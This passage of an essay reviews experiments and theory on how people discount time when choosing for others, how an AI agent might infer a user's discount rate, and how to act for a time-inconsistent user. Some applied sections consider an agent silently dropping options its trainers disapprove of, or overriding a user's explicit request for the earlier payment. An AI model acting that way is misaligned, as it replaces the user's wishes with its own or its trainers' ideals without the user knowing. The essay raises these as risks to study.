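In week 1, participants divided this work between weeks 2 and 3, once for themselves and once for another participant. In week 2, when the first batch was due, they made the same choices again without a reminder of their earlier answers. One randomly drawn decision determined the actual workload. A person without present bias should give roughly the same answer in both weeks.

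| Average number of tasks assigned to week 2 | Decided a week ahead | Decided on the day | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| For themselves | 23.85 | 22.73 | about 0.91 |
| For someone else | 23.35 | 23.05 | about 0.97 |

Participants cut their own workload by 4.7% when the day came, but the other person's by only 1.3%. Their β for others isn't statistically distinguishable from 1, which would mean no present bias. Individual participants varied a lot, though. Kölle and Wenner classified 47% of them as present-biased for themselves and 39% as present-biased for others.

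When choosing a week ahead, participants were slightly less patient for others than for themselves, giving others half a task less early work. When choosing on the day of the early work, they were slightly more patient for others, giving them about a third of a task more. These differences are tiny and could be chance, but they suggest how two experimenters could reach opposite conclusions by testing on different dates.

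Shapiro looked for the same difference in present bias and didn't clearly find it. When people chose for themselves, about 35% of their answers changed depending on whether the earlier payment was immediate, but these changes went in both directions about equally often. The share was slightly lower when they chose for partners, but the difference wasn't reliable. Kölle and Wenner warn that laboratory payments may be a poor way to detect present bias. People don't have to spend money on the day they receive it, whereas they have to do dull work when it is due.

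### What might explain the split

The table compares five of the experiments.

| Experiment | At stake | Real or imagined | Recipient | Choices for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and Tunney | Money | Imagined | Relatives, best friend, stranger | More patient, especially for strangers |
| Shapiro | Money | Real | Random partner | Slightly more patient |
| De Oliveira and Jacobson | Dull work | Real | Friend or stranger | Slightly less patient |
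| Zhao and colleagues | Time off | Imagined | Friend | Less patient, or in favor of less time off |
| Kölle and Wenner | Dull work | Real | Another participant | Less present-biased |

Whether the stakes are real or imagined doesn't explain the direction, because both results occur with each kind. This fits "Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same", a 2023 paper by Brañas-Garza and colleagues.

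The difference between money and time explains the results better. In the table, people are more patient for others with money and less patient for others with chores and free time. De Oliveira and Jacobson suggest that people don't think of putting off a task as impatience. In an online survey, more than 92% of respondents matched the words "patient" and "impatient" to the expected choices about money. For equivalent choices about a task, they used those words with no clear pattern and preferred to talk about procrastination and responsibility. But Rau found that people were impatient for others with payoffs, so money doesn't always make people more patient for others.

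Social distance seems to affect the size of the gap between people's choices for themselves and for others more than its direction. Ziegler and Tunney's participants were most patient when choosing for strangers, while de Oliveira and Jacobson's were, if anything, least patient when choosing for them. In both experiments, people's choices for a close friend were more like their choices for themselves.

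Another possibility is that people can be less tempted when choosing for others only if they are tempted when choosing for themselves. Kölle and Wenner's participants put off their own work when the day came, and were steadier when choosing for others. De Oliveira and Jacobson's students chose to do about 39 of the 60 minutes straight away even when postponing carried no penalty, so they had no procrastination to correct. A mistaken idea of what the other person wanted could then explain why they chose differently for others. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it fits both results.

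How people are matched may matter too. In *Other People's Money*, Vlaev and colleagues found that people who chose for someone who was also choosing for them were less patient. De Oliveira and Jacobson paired their students in the same way. Shapiro's partners seem to have chosen for each other as well, but they were more patient.

Finally, people may take less care over choices that don't affect them. Careless answers drift toward the middle, which looks like patience if people usually take the early money for themselves, and like impatience if they usually wait. This could explain part of the result from Zhao and colleagues, since 30 out of 50 is close to what random choices would produce. It fits de Oliveira and Jacobson's result less well, because their gap disappeared when the penalty for postponing was highest, where a drift toward the middle should be easiest to see. Kölle and Wenner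 checked whether people postponed less as the penalty for postponing rose. Their participants did so in 95% of choices for themselves and 92% of choices for others, so they were almost as careful with other people's work as with their own.

### Four explanations and what they predict

The most popular explanation is that immediate rewards, such as cash today or an afternoon without chores, tempt us much less when someone else would receive them. This predicts that people will choose differently for others than for themselves mainly when one option is immediate, and that the difference will be smaller for people they feel close to. Albrecht's brain scans, Kölle and Wenner's results and the stronger effect of immediate payments in Shapiro's experiment are all consistent with this. The economist Thomas Schelling had a similar idea in 1984 when he suggested that people on diets could "order each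 other's lunches".

Psychologists also use psychological distance to explain these choices. They argue that we think about distant people more abstractly, so we pay more attention to how good an outcome is and less to how convenient it is. That predicts more patience for strangers even when both payments are in the future. But Zhao and colleagues use the same theory to explain why their students were less patient for a friend, arguing that distance made them notice the cost of time off. Because the theory can explain both results, it doesn't help much in predicting new ones. The eye-tracking experiments in *The effect of psychological distance on intertemporal choice of the reward processing* (2024) also found that different kinds of distance had inconsistent effects.

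A paternalist proxy chooses what they think is good for the other person, whatever that person wants. Such a proxy should choose more patiently than the recipient would like, and learning the recipient's wishes should not change the choice. There are signs of paternalism in food choices. According to de Oliveira and Jacobson, Lusk and colleagues found in 2013 that people sometimes chose a healthier snack for others than for themselves.

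The remaining explanation is that proxies try to follow the other person's wishes but misjudge them. The error could go in either direction, but should shrink as the proxy learns more. De Oliveira and Jacobson favor this explanation of their results. Among students without information, 34% thought their friend was less patient than themselves, and 22% thought the friend was more patient. These beliefs can't all have been right, since everyone in the experiment was also somebody's friend.

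It is less clear which belief is mistaken. De Oliveira and Jacobson assume that people underestimate their friends. But they also cite 2017 work by Fedyk, in which people expected others to be more present-biased than themselves and were more accurate about the others. Someone who thinks a friend will put a task off, but that they themselves won't, may be wrong only about themselves.

These explanations are compatible, and there may be others. For example, *Intertemporal Altruism* (2021) raises the question of when a giver gets the satisfaction of giving. If it comes at the moment of choosing, the giver loses nothing when the other person has to wait, so it is easy to be patient on that person's behalf.

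### Do people impose their own ideals?

In all of these experiments, the proxy picks the outcome. In practice, people more often influence each other by deciding which options are available. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels had some participants decide which combinations of earlier and later payments another participant could choose from. Those who set the options often removed the impatient ones, even when they could have given advice instead, and they believed that this helped the other participant.

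Ambuehl and colleagues found that participants acted as if they wanted to bring other people's choices into line with their own aspirations. A person who aspired to be patient removed impatient options for others, whether or not those others shared the aspiration. The researchers found little support for another possible motive, that people want to protect others from temptations they have trouble resisting themselves, such as taking quick money.

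Participants also removed impatient options when every payment was in the future. Present bias can't justify that, because no option offered immediate gratification. Their choices in the laboratory also predicted their support for real paternalistic policies.

This seems to conflict with de Oliveira and Jacobson, who reject paternalism as an explanation for their result. They argue that a paternalist would hardly push people to procrastinate more. That is reasonable for their experiment, but it doesn't show that paternalism is rare elsewhere. People may restrict others' choices for paternalistic reasons when they decide which options to offer, but try to guess the other person's wishes when they have to pick a single outcome.

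### A calmer view or a misreading?

A proxy who is more patient than the person they choose for may be seeing that person's interests more calmly than the person can in the moment, or may have misread what the person wants. Either could also be true of an AI agent that waits for the $2,600 when its user would have taken the $2,000.

The student proxies in De Oliveira and Jacobson's experiment erred toward impatience. In a second version, each student saw, before choosing, how the recipient had described their own patience on a five-point scale from "very patient" to "very impatient". This should have helped if the proxies had been misreading the recipient, but made no difference if they had been imposing their own view of what was good for the recipient.

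The average gap fell from 1.35 minutes to almost exactly zero for friends, but only from 2.83 to 2.51 minutes for strangers. De Oliveira and Jacobson conclude that proxies have good intentions but guess poorly, and that information helps when the two people know each other.

I find this plausible but weakly supported. The improvement for friends is small enough to be due to chance. The two versions also ran about a year and a half apart with different students, so something other than the information may have changed. The content of the information hardly seemed to matter either, since proxies didn't reliably give more early work to recipients who called themselves patient. The average error disappeared, but there was little sign that proxies were adapting to the individual.

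Students who described themselves as patient didn't reliably choose more patiently for themselves either, so a proxy who took the description at face value might have done no better than one who ignored it.

Kölle and Wenner's results give some support to the calmer view. Their proxies resisted the last-minute urge to postpone, which the recipients might have appreciated. But this consistency doesn't show that the proxies chose what the recipients wanted. On the day, the proxies chose 23.05 tasks, which was closer to what people chose for themselves that day (22.73) than to what people had planned (23.85). If the plan is what people really wanted, the proxies still fell short of it. Whether the plan should count for more than the later choice is a separate question about time inconsistency that experiments on proxies can't settle.

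### What follows for an AI agent

These experiments don't identify a good human helper's discount rate that a developer could copy. The direction of the gap between how people choose for themselves and for others depends on the task, and the gap is small compared with the differences between people. Shapiro's effects, for example, were 10 to 20% as large as the standard deviation of his participants' discount rates. Making an agent slightly more or less patient than the average user would therefore do little good if it still treated every user as average.

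Some of these explanations also fit software better than others. An agent has no reason to be tempted by a user's $2,000, so if temptation alone caused present bias, an agent choosing for users should have none. Yet many models in the test by Fish and colleagues were least patient over the shortest delay, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's explanations were guesses about the user. That resembles a proxy with mistaken beliefs more than one with weak self-control.

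If so, the remedy is better information about the user. De Oliveira and Jacobson's results suggest that asking "are you a patient person?" is a poor way to get it. The answer may reflect how people like to see themselves, and even an honest answer doesn't tell the agent whether to wait three years for an extra $600. The user's debts and savings, or the choices they make in a few concrete examples, would be easier to use.

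The work by Ambuehl and colleagues suggests a different risk. An agent often narrows down the options before its user sees them, for instance by showing three payment plans out of twenty. If the people who train and grade the agent admire patience, it may learn to leave out plans with lower payments now and more interest later. Each plan it shows could be sensible, but the user would have no way of knowing what was missing. GPT-5.2's very thrifty advice could also come from its trainers' ideals, though nobody has traced it to them.

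Developers could test for these problems with the same method researchers use on people. They would ask users to make a set of choices, have the agent make the same choices for each user, and then have it choose again after giving it some facts about that user. The agent's choices should move closer to the users' if it had been misreading them, but should barely change if it was imposing an ideal. Developers would have to compare the choices person by person. If half the users wanted $2,000 now and half wanted to wait, an agent could match that split exactly and still choose wrongly for every user.

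## Learning a user's discount rate from what the user does and says

An agent needs a discount rate it can apply to new offers because it can't ask its user about every bill and subscription, though it could ask about some choices, such as whether they want $2,000 now or $2,600 in three years. Economists have spent decades inferring such rates from people's choices, mostly with choice lists, allocation tasks, and records of saving and borrowing.

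### How researchers measure a rate

A choice list is a table in which each row might offer $2,000 now or a larger sum in three years, with the larger sum starting at $2,100 and rising by $100 a row. A user who takes the early money up to the $2,500 row and waits from $2,600 onwards has a rate between 7.4% and 8.7%. Researchers can also get a single figure instead of a range by asking people to name the later sum themselves, as Thaler did when he asked what later sum would be worth as much to them as $15 now.

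Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021) explain in *Individual Discount Rates* that when people answer a list of choices between earlier and later payments, the first rows can influence answers to the later ones, and some people switch back and forth between the two payments. A payment today is also less trouble and less risky than one next month. Many researchers therefore use a front-end delay, which moves the earlier payment slightly into the future so that both involve waiting.

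Another problem is that the usual calculation treats every additional dollar as equally satisfying. Suppose satisfaction grows with the square root of the amount instead. Someone who finds $2,000 now and $2,600 in three years equally good then discounts satisfaction at 4.4% a year, half the 8.7% that the dollar amounts imply.

Researchers can use allocation tasks to estimate both a person's discount rate and how quickly their satisfaction levels off as they get more money. The person divides a sum between two dates, and every dollar moved to the later date grows by a stated percentage. Someone who values all dollars equally puts everything on one date, while someone who gets less from each extra dollar spreads the money out. Kölle and Wenner used a similar design in an experiment where people divided dull work between two weeks.

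An agent with access to a user's accounts already has saving and borrowing records, so it doesn't need an experiment to get them. Economists usually fit a life-cycle model to such records, as Choukhmane and colleagues did with the simulated followers of GPT-5.2. Inferring a discount rate directly from account interest rates is riskier. Suppose a user keeps $3,000 in savings at 4% while owing $3,000 on a credit card at 20%. The savings suggest a discount rate below 4%, and the debt suggests one above 20%. More likely, the user wants money for emergencies or hasn't thought about it, in which case neither interest rate is much evidence of the user's patience.

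### How much people differ

Matousek and colleagues collected 927 estimates from 56 experimental studies. The yearly rates ranged from minus 40% to 1,370%, with a mean of 80% and a median of 37%. The mean may be high partly because researchers tend to discard negative estimates as implausible but keep very large ones. Correcting for this gave a mean of 33%, and other methods gave 15 to 28%. These corrections are uncertain because many experiments never offer a smaller later payment and so can't produce a negative rate.

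Laboratory experiments found higher discount rates than field experiments, and students were less patient than broader samples. Rates did not differ systematically between real and hypothetical rewards.

Individual studies can give much lower figures. *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time* (Wiegand, 2026) reports a median of 5.7% for students at the University of Oregon, and cites earlier estimates of 9 to 10% for Danish adults and 20 to 24% for French undergraduates. The table applies these rates, compounded annually, to the $2,600.

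| Estimate | Yearly rate | Value today of $2,600 in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Published experiments, mean | 80% | $446 |
| Published experiments, median | 37% | $1,011 |
| Published experiments, corrected mean | 33% | $1,105 |
| French undergraduates | 20–24% | $1,364–$1,505 |
| Danish adults | 9–10% | $1,953–$2,008 |
| Oregon students, median | 5.7% | $2,202 |

An agent would take the $2,000 if it assumed its user had the discount rate typical of the published experiments, but would wait if it assumed the rate typical of Oregon students.

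A user's discount rate for money may not apply to other things. Matousek and colleagues found that people were less patient about health than about money. Present bias is also weaker for money. In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang put β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards, so any delay at all takes about 6% off the value of money but 25% off the value of things like food or free time. An agent that learned its user's patience from bank transfers could badly misjudge when to book the user's dental appointments.

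### One person over twelve weeks

Wiegand and two co-authors also tested whether a person's discount rate stays the same over time. They gave 153 students a survey every two weeks for twelve weeks, and 79 completed all seven surveys. The students chose between tickets for an earlier and a later drawing for $300. Each ticket had a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning, so even the 242 tickets always offered for the later drawing had an expected value of only about 73 cents.

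Among the 79 students, the annual discount rate implied by choices with an eight-week delay rose from 23.2% in the first survey to 47.6% in the last. Over that period, 59% became less patient, 32% became more patient, and 9% stayed the same. Some of this was noise, but the trend was statistically significant for 43 students.

Wiegand doesn't think people generally become less patient as the months pass. The change may be specific to these students in those weeks, which included final exams, or it may come from answering similar questions repeatedly. The stakes were also tiny. Still, an agent shouldn't assume that a discount rate it measured in March still applies to the user in June.

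The same data show how a short delay can give a misleading yearly discount rate. At the start, the students discounted by about 3% for a two-week wait, which compounds to 124% a year. But when the researchers allowed for present bias, the estimated yearly rate was only about 11%, because nearly all of the 3% was a one-off penalty for not getting the drawing immediately. An agent that infers a yearly rate from what someone pays extra for next-day delivery could end up applying an absurd rate to their pension.

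### Inferring goals and patience together

Outside an experiment, nobody arranges a user's choices into neat rows. Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of machine-learning methods for working backwards from behavior to goals. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare it in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a closely related family of methods in economics. Both describe a person as moving between situations, called states, and choosing an action in each. The value of action a in state s is

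Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × E[V(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, a number for how much the person likes what happens now. V(s′) is the value of the next state, E averages over the possible next states, and δ is the discount factor. The person usually picks the action with the highest Q, with some randomness. The software searches for the rewards that make the person's actual choices most likely.

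This can work on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that learned travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Patience matters a great deal for savings but hardly at all on a drive across town, and the formula may not isolate it. A person may favor an immediate option because r is high for that option or because δ is low, and both produce the same choice.

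A user who has turned down many offers of later money may show the agent a steady pattern of giving up $2,000 now only for $3,644 or more in three years. The user may discount at 20% a year and value a dollar equally at any time, or may be a patient student who discounts at 2% but is short of money. For the student, a dollar now does 1.72 times as much good as one in three years, when they expect to have a good salary. The table measures each option in units of the satisfaction that a dollar would bring in three years, before discounting.

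| | Impatient user (20%) | Patient student (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 now | 2,000 | 3,432 |
| $3,644 in three years | 2,000 | 3,432 |
| After graduation: $2,000 at once | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| After graduation: $2,600 three years later | 1,427 | 2,449 |

Both users have the same cut-off today. If the student's need for money eases steadily, by 18% a year, the two users' cut-offs will also match at every other delay, so an agent couldn't tell them apart with a longer choice list. But the student would wait for the $2,600 after graduating, when money is no longer tight, and the impatient user still wouldn't. An agent that had settled on a 20% discount rate for the student would then take the wrong payment.

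To separate the two explanations, the agent needs a change that affects the user's future but not their present. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes this approach. Suppose an electricity company announces that prices will double in two years. Fridges cost the same to buy today and to run this year, so if the user now picks a more efficient one, it must be because they care about later bills. How much more they will pay for it indicates their discount factor.

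In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018), Abbring and Daljord show that even such a change may leave more than one possible discount factor, though only a finite number. Present bias adds a second unknown, so the agent would need at least two such changes. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that, for any combination of β and δ that fits those changes, some set of goals will explain the rest of the user's choices.

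### When the agent already knows the discount factor

Even if the agent learns exactly how its user discounts, the user's behavior doesn't determine their goals. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that one can add certain hypothetical rewards and penalties that cancel out, which leaves the best behavior unchanged, so the same behavior can fit different goals.

For example, if a user has a yearly discount factor of 0.8, the software might wrongly conclude that opening a savings plan gives the user an 80-point thrill, then a 100-point disappointment a year later. The user would value that disappointment at 100 × 0.8 = 80 points today, so the two feelings cancel. Because they don't change any of the user's choices, no amount of data can rule them out. But if the agent plans with a more patient factor of 0.98, the disappointment counts for 98 points, which makes the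 savings plan appear to leave the user 18 points worse off.

Skalse and Abate (2025) prove a general version of this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. They consider people with any discount function, including a hyperbolic one, who either stick to their original plan, replan at every step without expecting to change their minds again, or foresee their own changes of mind. In nearly every environment where the task eventually ends, a different set of goals would produce exactly the same behavior as the person's true goals, so even unlimited data on that behavior couldn't show which set is the true one. If the agent then plans with a discount function that weighs the next step differently from the person's, the two sets of goals lead it to behave differently.

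This matters for anyone who wants to learn a user's goals from their impatient behavior and pursue those goals patiently. The theorem also covers two exponential discounters with different rates, so the problem isn't limited to people with present bias. But it proves only that a misleading set of goals exists, and software that assumes people have ordinary goals would probably reject an unexplained 100-point disappointment. Observing the same person in different environments can also help, because imaginary rewards that cancel out in one may not cancel out in another.

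### What a robo-adviser would need to know

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the discount factor is known. In *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, Cao, Wu and Xu (2024) try to infer it along with a client's other preferences, for use by automated investment managers.

Cao and colleagues prove that an adviser can infer both a client's attitude to risk and their discount rate from how they invest and spend, even if the discount rate varies over time. The client splits wealth between a stock and a safe bond and spends some of it along the way. The share in stocks indicates how the client feels about risk, and so how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them. Once the adviser knows that, they can work out the discount rate from how the client's spending changes over time.

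The proof needs strong assumptions. The client must invest and spend optimally, and the adviser must know how the stock and bond behave. The adviser must also know what the client would do at every date and level of wealth, whereas a bank statement shows only what they did at the levels they reached. The client's plan must also satisfy a technical condition that keeps the effects of wealth and discounting separate.

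For the practical version, the researchers assume exponential discounting and a utility function whose general form the adviser knows. They prove that the model fits behavior better at the true rate than at nearby rates, so a search that starts close enough should find it. They tested the method on two simulated investment problems. Real clients, who may have present bias, forget about accounts or follow stock tips from relatives, would be a much harder test.

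### What else gets into the choices

Lack of cash can look like impatience. A user with card debt at 20% should take the $2,000 however patient they are, so their choice reflects the card's interest rate rather than their patience. A user with good credit who can borrow and save freely at 7% does best to accept any safe offer that pays more than 7%, so a choice list would also measure the bank's rate instead of the user's own discount rate.

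Matousek and colleagues found some evidence that access to cash matters. People discounted health, vacations and kisses from movie stars more steeply than money, and these rewards are harder to borrow against than future money.

Distrust can also make a user seem more impatient than they are. Wiegand and co-authors recruited at their own university partly so that students would believe they would receive the delayed prizes, and they gave out a supervisor's office address and phone number. An agent that infers a discount rate from past transactions can't control for trust in this way. A user who accepted $80 from a roommate today instead of $100 next month has an implied rate of well over 200% a year, but they may have doubted that the roommate would pay, so the agent shouldn't apply that rate to a government bond.

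Expected price rises also push up the discount rate that a user's choices imply, so that rate can fall when inflation falls, even if the user's patience hasn't changed. Someone who rushes to buy a washing machine before a new import tax may look impulsive in the records even though they were planning ahead.

Some companies also profit when users act on impulse. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants calm music while working. The user picks the first song, and the service then automatically plays songs that keep people listening, because longer sessions bring in more advertising money. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model such platforms and show that changes which increase use can make users less happy, and that use can climb steadily until people suddenly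 quit "cold turkey". An agent that learned from such a platform's logs would mistake the rising use for enjoyment until the user quit.

### Asking or watching

An agent could avoid some of these problems by asking users to describe their preferences. The best direct comparison of the two approaches is an experiment by Ellis and Huang (2026), *Should I State or Should I Show?*, though it studied preferences about risk, not time.

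The 267 American participants first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, with their earlier choices still in view. Finally, they made 13 new choices. The researchers set up two agents for each person, both using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They gave one agent only the person's first 13 choices and the other only the written instructions, and had both predict the new choices.

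| What the agent had | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The gap between choices and instructions is only three points, but it is statistically reliable, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave similar results. Two choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided the questions were not too easy. Claude's instructions did nearly as well as the choices, which suggests that words can convey these preferences but people struggle to find the right ones. The instructions people wrote averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's.

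Predictions based on choices were more accurate for 46% of participants, and those based on instructions were for 28%. Among participants for whom one agent was more accurate, only 56% picked that agent, which isn't reliably better than chance.

People probably find it hard to describe their own patience, as the uninformative self-ratings in de Oliveira and Jacobson's experiment suggest, but a few good questions should help an agent estimate it. Asking whether someone prefers $2,000 now or $10,000 in three years is nearly useless, because almost everyone would wait. An agent could first offer a choice between $2,000 now and $2,600 in three years, then change the later amount to $2,250 for users who would wait and $3,600 for those who wouldn't. The two answers would place each user's discount rate in one of four bands, with boundaries at 3.9%, 8.7% and 19.6% a year, continuously compounded.

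Other parts of the result may not transfer. The session took 27 minutes on average, so the result doesn't show whether choices still predict behavior after the kind of drift that Wiegand found. The earlier choices were also made in an experiment, where card debt and unreliable roommates didn't affect them. The researchers could treat the new choices as the right answers, but an agent may not be able to. Ellis and Huang point out that with present bias, what people say and what they do may diverge, and it may be unclear which is their true preference.

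An agent has to decide what to do when a user's choices and instructions conflict, and its underlying model may determine this without anyone noticing. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

### The case for following the revealed rate

There is a strong case for inferring the discount rate from the trade-offs a user actually makes, because the user owns the money and will live with the result. People differ so much that any single rate would be wrong for most of them. Inferring the rate from the user's choices also leaves less room for the ideals of whoever trained the agent. If a user would rather have a good holiday at 30 than a slightly larger pension at 70, the agent has no obvious right to disagree.

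Behavior reflects what people can afford and what they get wrong as well as what they want, and an agent should treat constraints and errors differently. A user with card debt at 20% has a good reason to want money soon, and the agent should act on that reason until the debt is gone. If the agent records this reason as a 20% discount rate, it will keep choosing smaller, earlier payments for years afterwards. But if a user chose an appliance without knowing its running costs, the agent should correct the mistake instead of copying it.

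Supporters of the revealed rate can accept both corrections, because neither replaces the user's values with someone else's. The agent only supplies facts the user lacked or notices that their circumstances have changed. Errors are harder to define when a user who has all the facts plans on Monday to save a bonus and spends it on Friday, because both choices are the user's own and they imply different rates.

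## Acting for a user whose preferences change with time

Suppose a user can have $100 in 52 weeks or $110 in 53 weeks. The user has a β of 0.7, does no other discounting, and spends money on the day it arrives. Today both payments are in the future and get a weight of 0.7, so the user values the $110 at $77 and the $100 at $70, and prefers the $110. After 52 weeks, the $100 is available immediately and gets full weight, while the $110 is still a week away and valued at $77, so the user now prefers the $100. Economists call it time inconsistency when a person's ranking of the same two dated options changes as the dates approach, without any new information.

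A user with present bias would not switch if their β is above 100/110, or about 0.91, because the extra $10 then makes up for the week's wait. The average β that Cheung, Tymula and Wang found for money is above this threshold, but their average for other rewards is below it, so an agent should probably expect more reversals over gym sessions and takeaways than over bank transfers.

The agent could follow the instruction the user gives when planning, follow what the user says when the money is due, or ignore β and apply the user's long-run rate, which is zero here. The table adds a second offer, which the user hears about only today.

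| What the agent does | $100 in week 52 or $110 in week 53 | $100 today or $110 next week |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the user at the planning date | $110 | $100 |
| Obeys the user at the payment date | $100 | $100 |
| Drops β and keeps the long-run rate | $110 | $110 |

For the year-ahead offer, an agent that follows the user's plan and an agent that drops β choose the same payment. They choose differently when one option is immediate the first time the user considers the offer. If the choice is between $100 today and $110 next week, the user asks for the $100. An agent that drops β takes the $110 instead, against the only request the user has made.

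### Why people abandon their own plans

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) argued that people who draw up the best possible spending plan generally won't follow it, even if nothing unexpected happens, unless they discount all future dates at one constant rate.

The problem comes from discounting a date by how far away it is. A person may look forward to champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday, and that reason applies equally in January and August. But if the date matters less to them merely because it is eight months away, it will matter more as it gets closer, and the best plan may change. With a constant discount rate, though, the weights of any two future dates rise by the same proportion, so the choice between them stays the same.

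In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish naive people, who expect to keep to their plans, from sophisticated people, who know they will be tempted. The paper's main examples involve four movies on four successive Saturdays, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the viewer. In one, the person must write a report on one of the Saturdays and miss that day's movie. In the other, the person has a coupon for a single movie. Both types of people have a β of 0.5.

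| | Writes the report in | Uses the coupon in |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Week 1, missing the 3 | Week 4, seeing the 13 |
| Naive | Week 4, missing the 13 | Week 3, seeing the 8 |
| Sophisticated | Week 2, missing the 5 | Week 1, seeing the 3 |

In week 1, the naive person compares missing a movie worth 3 now with missing one worth 5 next week, which counts for only 2.5, and puts off the report. The naive person does the same in weeks 2 and 3, and so misses the best movie, worth 13. The sophisticated person also puts off the report in week 1, but knows they would put it off again in week 3. Waiting in week 2 would therefore mean missing the best movie, which counts for 6.5, so the sophisticated person writes the report then and misses the movie worth 5.

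In the coupon example, foresight makes the outcome worse. The sophisticated person knows that they would give in to the third movie, so they see no point in holding out past the second, or even past the first. They end up at the worst movie of the four. An agent that can predict its user's lapses should be careful about announcing them, since a user who hears "you usually spend your bonus by March" may decide to spend it in January.

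### Which discount functions keep an agent consistent

Software can abandon its own plans in the same way. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, consider an artificial agent that may use a different set of weights at each step of its life. Write dₖ(t) for the weight that the agent gives, at step k, to a reward at step t. They prove that the agent sticks to its plans in every environment exactly when each k has a positive number αₖ such that

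dₖ(t) = αₖ × d₁(t) for all t from k onwards

To stay consistent over time, an agent's later weights must be its original weights, all scaled by the same amount. If the weights depend only on the length of the delay, only exponential discounting meets this condition, as Strotz found. But an agent can use other curves and stay consistent if it ties its weights to calendar dates. For example, it could weight every year before the user's 90th birthday equally and ignore the years after it.

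To show what can go wrong, Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. At each step it can collect a reward or wait for a slightly larger one, and the rewards run 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, and so on. Waiting one more step always looks better, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing. A shopping agent that always looked one week ahead for a better price might similarly never buy anything.

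Small inconsistencies are less of a worry. Lattimore and Hutter show that the resulting loss, judged by the agent's original weights, is limited by how much the weights change from step to step, so rounding errors do little harm. An agent that knows its weights will change a lot can treat its later selves as other players in a game and look for a plan that none of them would want to deviate from. Such a plan exists under fairly general conditions, but there may be more than one. The agent that waits forever has two, one in which it would collect at odd-numbered steps and one at even-numbered steps, and they yield different rewards. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to choose consistent weights.

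In the example of the $100 and the $110, an agent that does what its user wants at the payment date is as inconsistent as the user. The other two agents in the table pass the test. One keeps the weights the user has today, 1 for today and 0.7 for every later week, and the other gives every week a weight of 1. These weights are proportional from next week onwards, so the two agents disagree only about how much today counts relative to later weeks. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one over the other. It also doesn't show that consistency is worth having if the user no longer wants what the agent is pursuing.

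### Which self has authority

O'Donoghue and Rabin favor what they call the long-run perspective. They judge outcomes by the preferences a person would have in an imagined period before the first decision, when the person weighs all later periods equally. They accept that such judgments are "in principle problematic", because a change that helps the person at one time may hurt them at another.

In defense, they argue that the obvious alternative, requiring the person to agree at every date, is too strict because it can leave two outcomes unranked even when the person strongly prefers one at almost every date. The user in the example prefers the $110 in each of the 52 weeks before the $100 falls due, and the $100 only in week 52. O'Donoghue and Rabin also show that even a slight present bias can severely harm a naive person, because the losses from repeated postponement add up.

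In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) count one option as better than a second only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. This rule never overrules a choice, but it gives no ranking where choices conflict. The user picks the $110 at one date and the $100 at another, so neither counts as better.

Their criterion still settles many cases. With a β of 0.7, the user would wait for anything above about $143 even in week 52, so an agent can safely wait for $150. It can also safely refuse to wait for $95. Only later payments between $100 and $143 remain unsettled, and for a user with a β of 0.95 that range shrinks to between $100 and about $105. Bernheim and Rangel also allow for refinements, such as setting aside choices that rest on a mistake, but somebody would first have to show that taking the $100 is a mistake rather than a preference.

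A more basic objection is that the user at the time of planning has no special standing over the same user later. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and compared them to brothers who take turns running a family estate. It is hard to see why the eldest brother's views on how the others should divide the money after his death should bind them, however firm those views are. It is also easy for the user to choose patience a year in advance, because the waiting comes later.

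Strotz thought that people could divide money between future dates about as well as any state agency could do it for them, as long as none of those dates was close. He would have let them bind themselves, provided the commitment started a couple of years later. On that view, an agent should trust the instructions its user gives today about weeks 52 and 53, and worry more about a request for cash this afternoon.

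*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models present-biased behavior without a conflict between selves. A single person's patience varies at random from one period to the next. The person knows this and plans for each possibility, but may overestimate the chance of being patient. In the extreme case, someone who is sure of being patient and never is behaves exactly like a naive person with present bias. In this model, the agent has no wiser self to protect. The user who takes the $100 is following their own plan for an impatient week, and their only mistake was to think such weeks unlikely.

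This changes how we judge people's borrowing, as well as how we explain it. Heidhues and Kőszegi earlier judged borrowing from the long-run perspective and concluded that people with present bias borrow too much and repay too late. Chatterjee and Garrett find that consumption often comes too late instead, partly because lenders design contracts for the patient person the borrower expects to become. In those cases, holding borrowers to their plans would make matters worse.

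An agent that watched a user for long enough might tell the two accounts apart. Someone whose patience varies will sometimes turn down immediate cash, whereas someone with a steady β of 0.7 will lapse every time. But a user who lapses every time fits both accounts. The long-run perspective seems most convincing for small, recurring temptations, such as a nightly takeaway, where the user would reject the overall pattern on almost any day. It is weaker for a single large payment, because the user may have reasons in week 52 that an agent can't see.

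### When impatience is poor foresight

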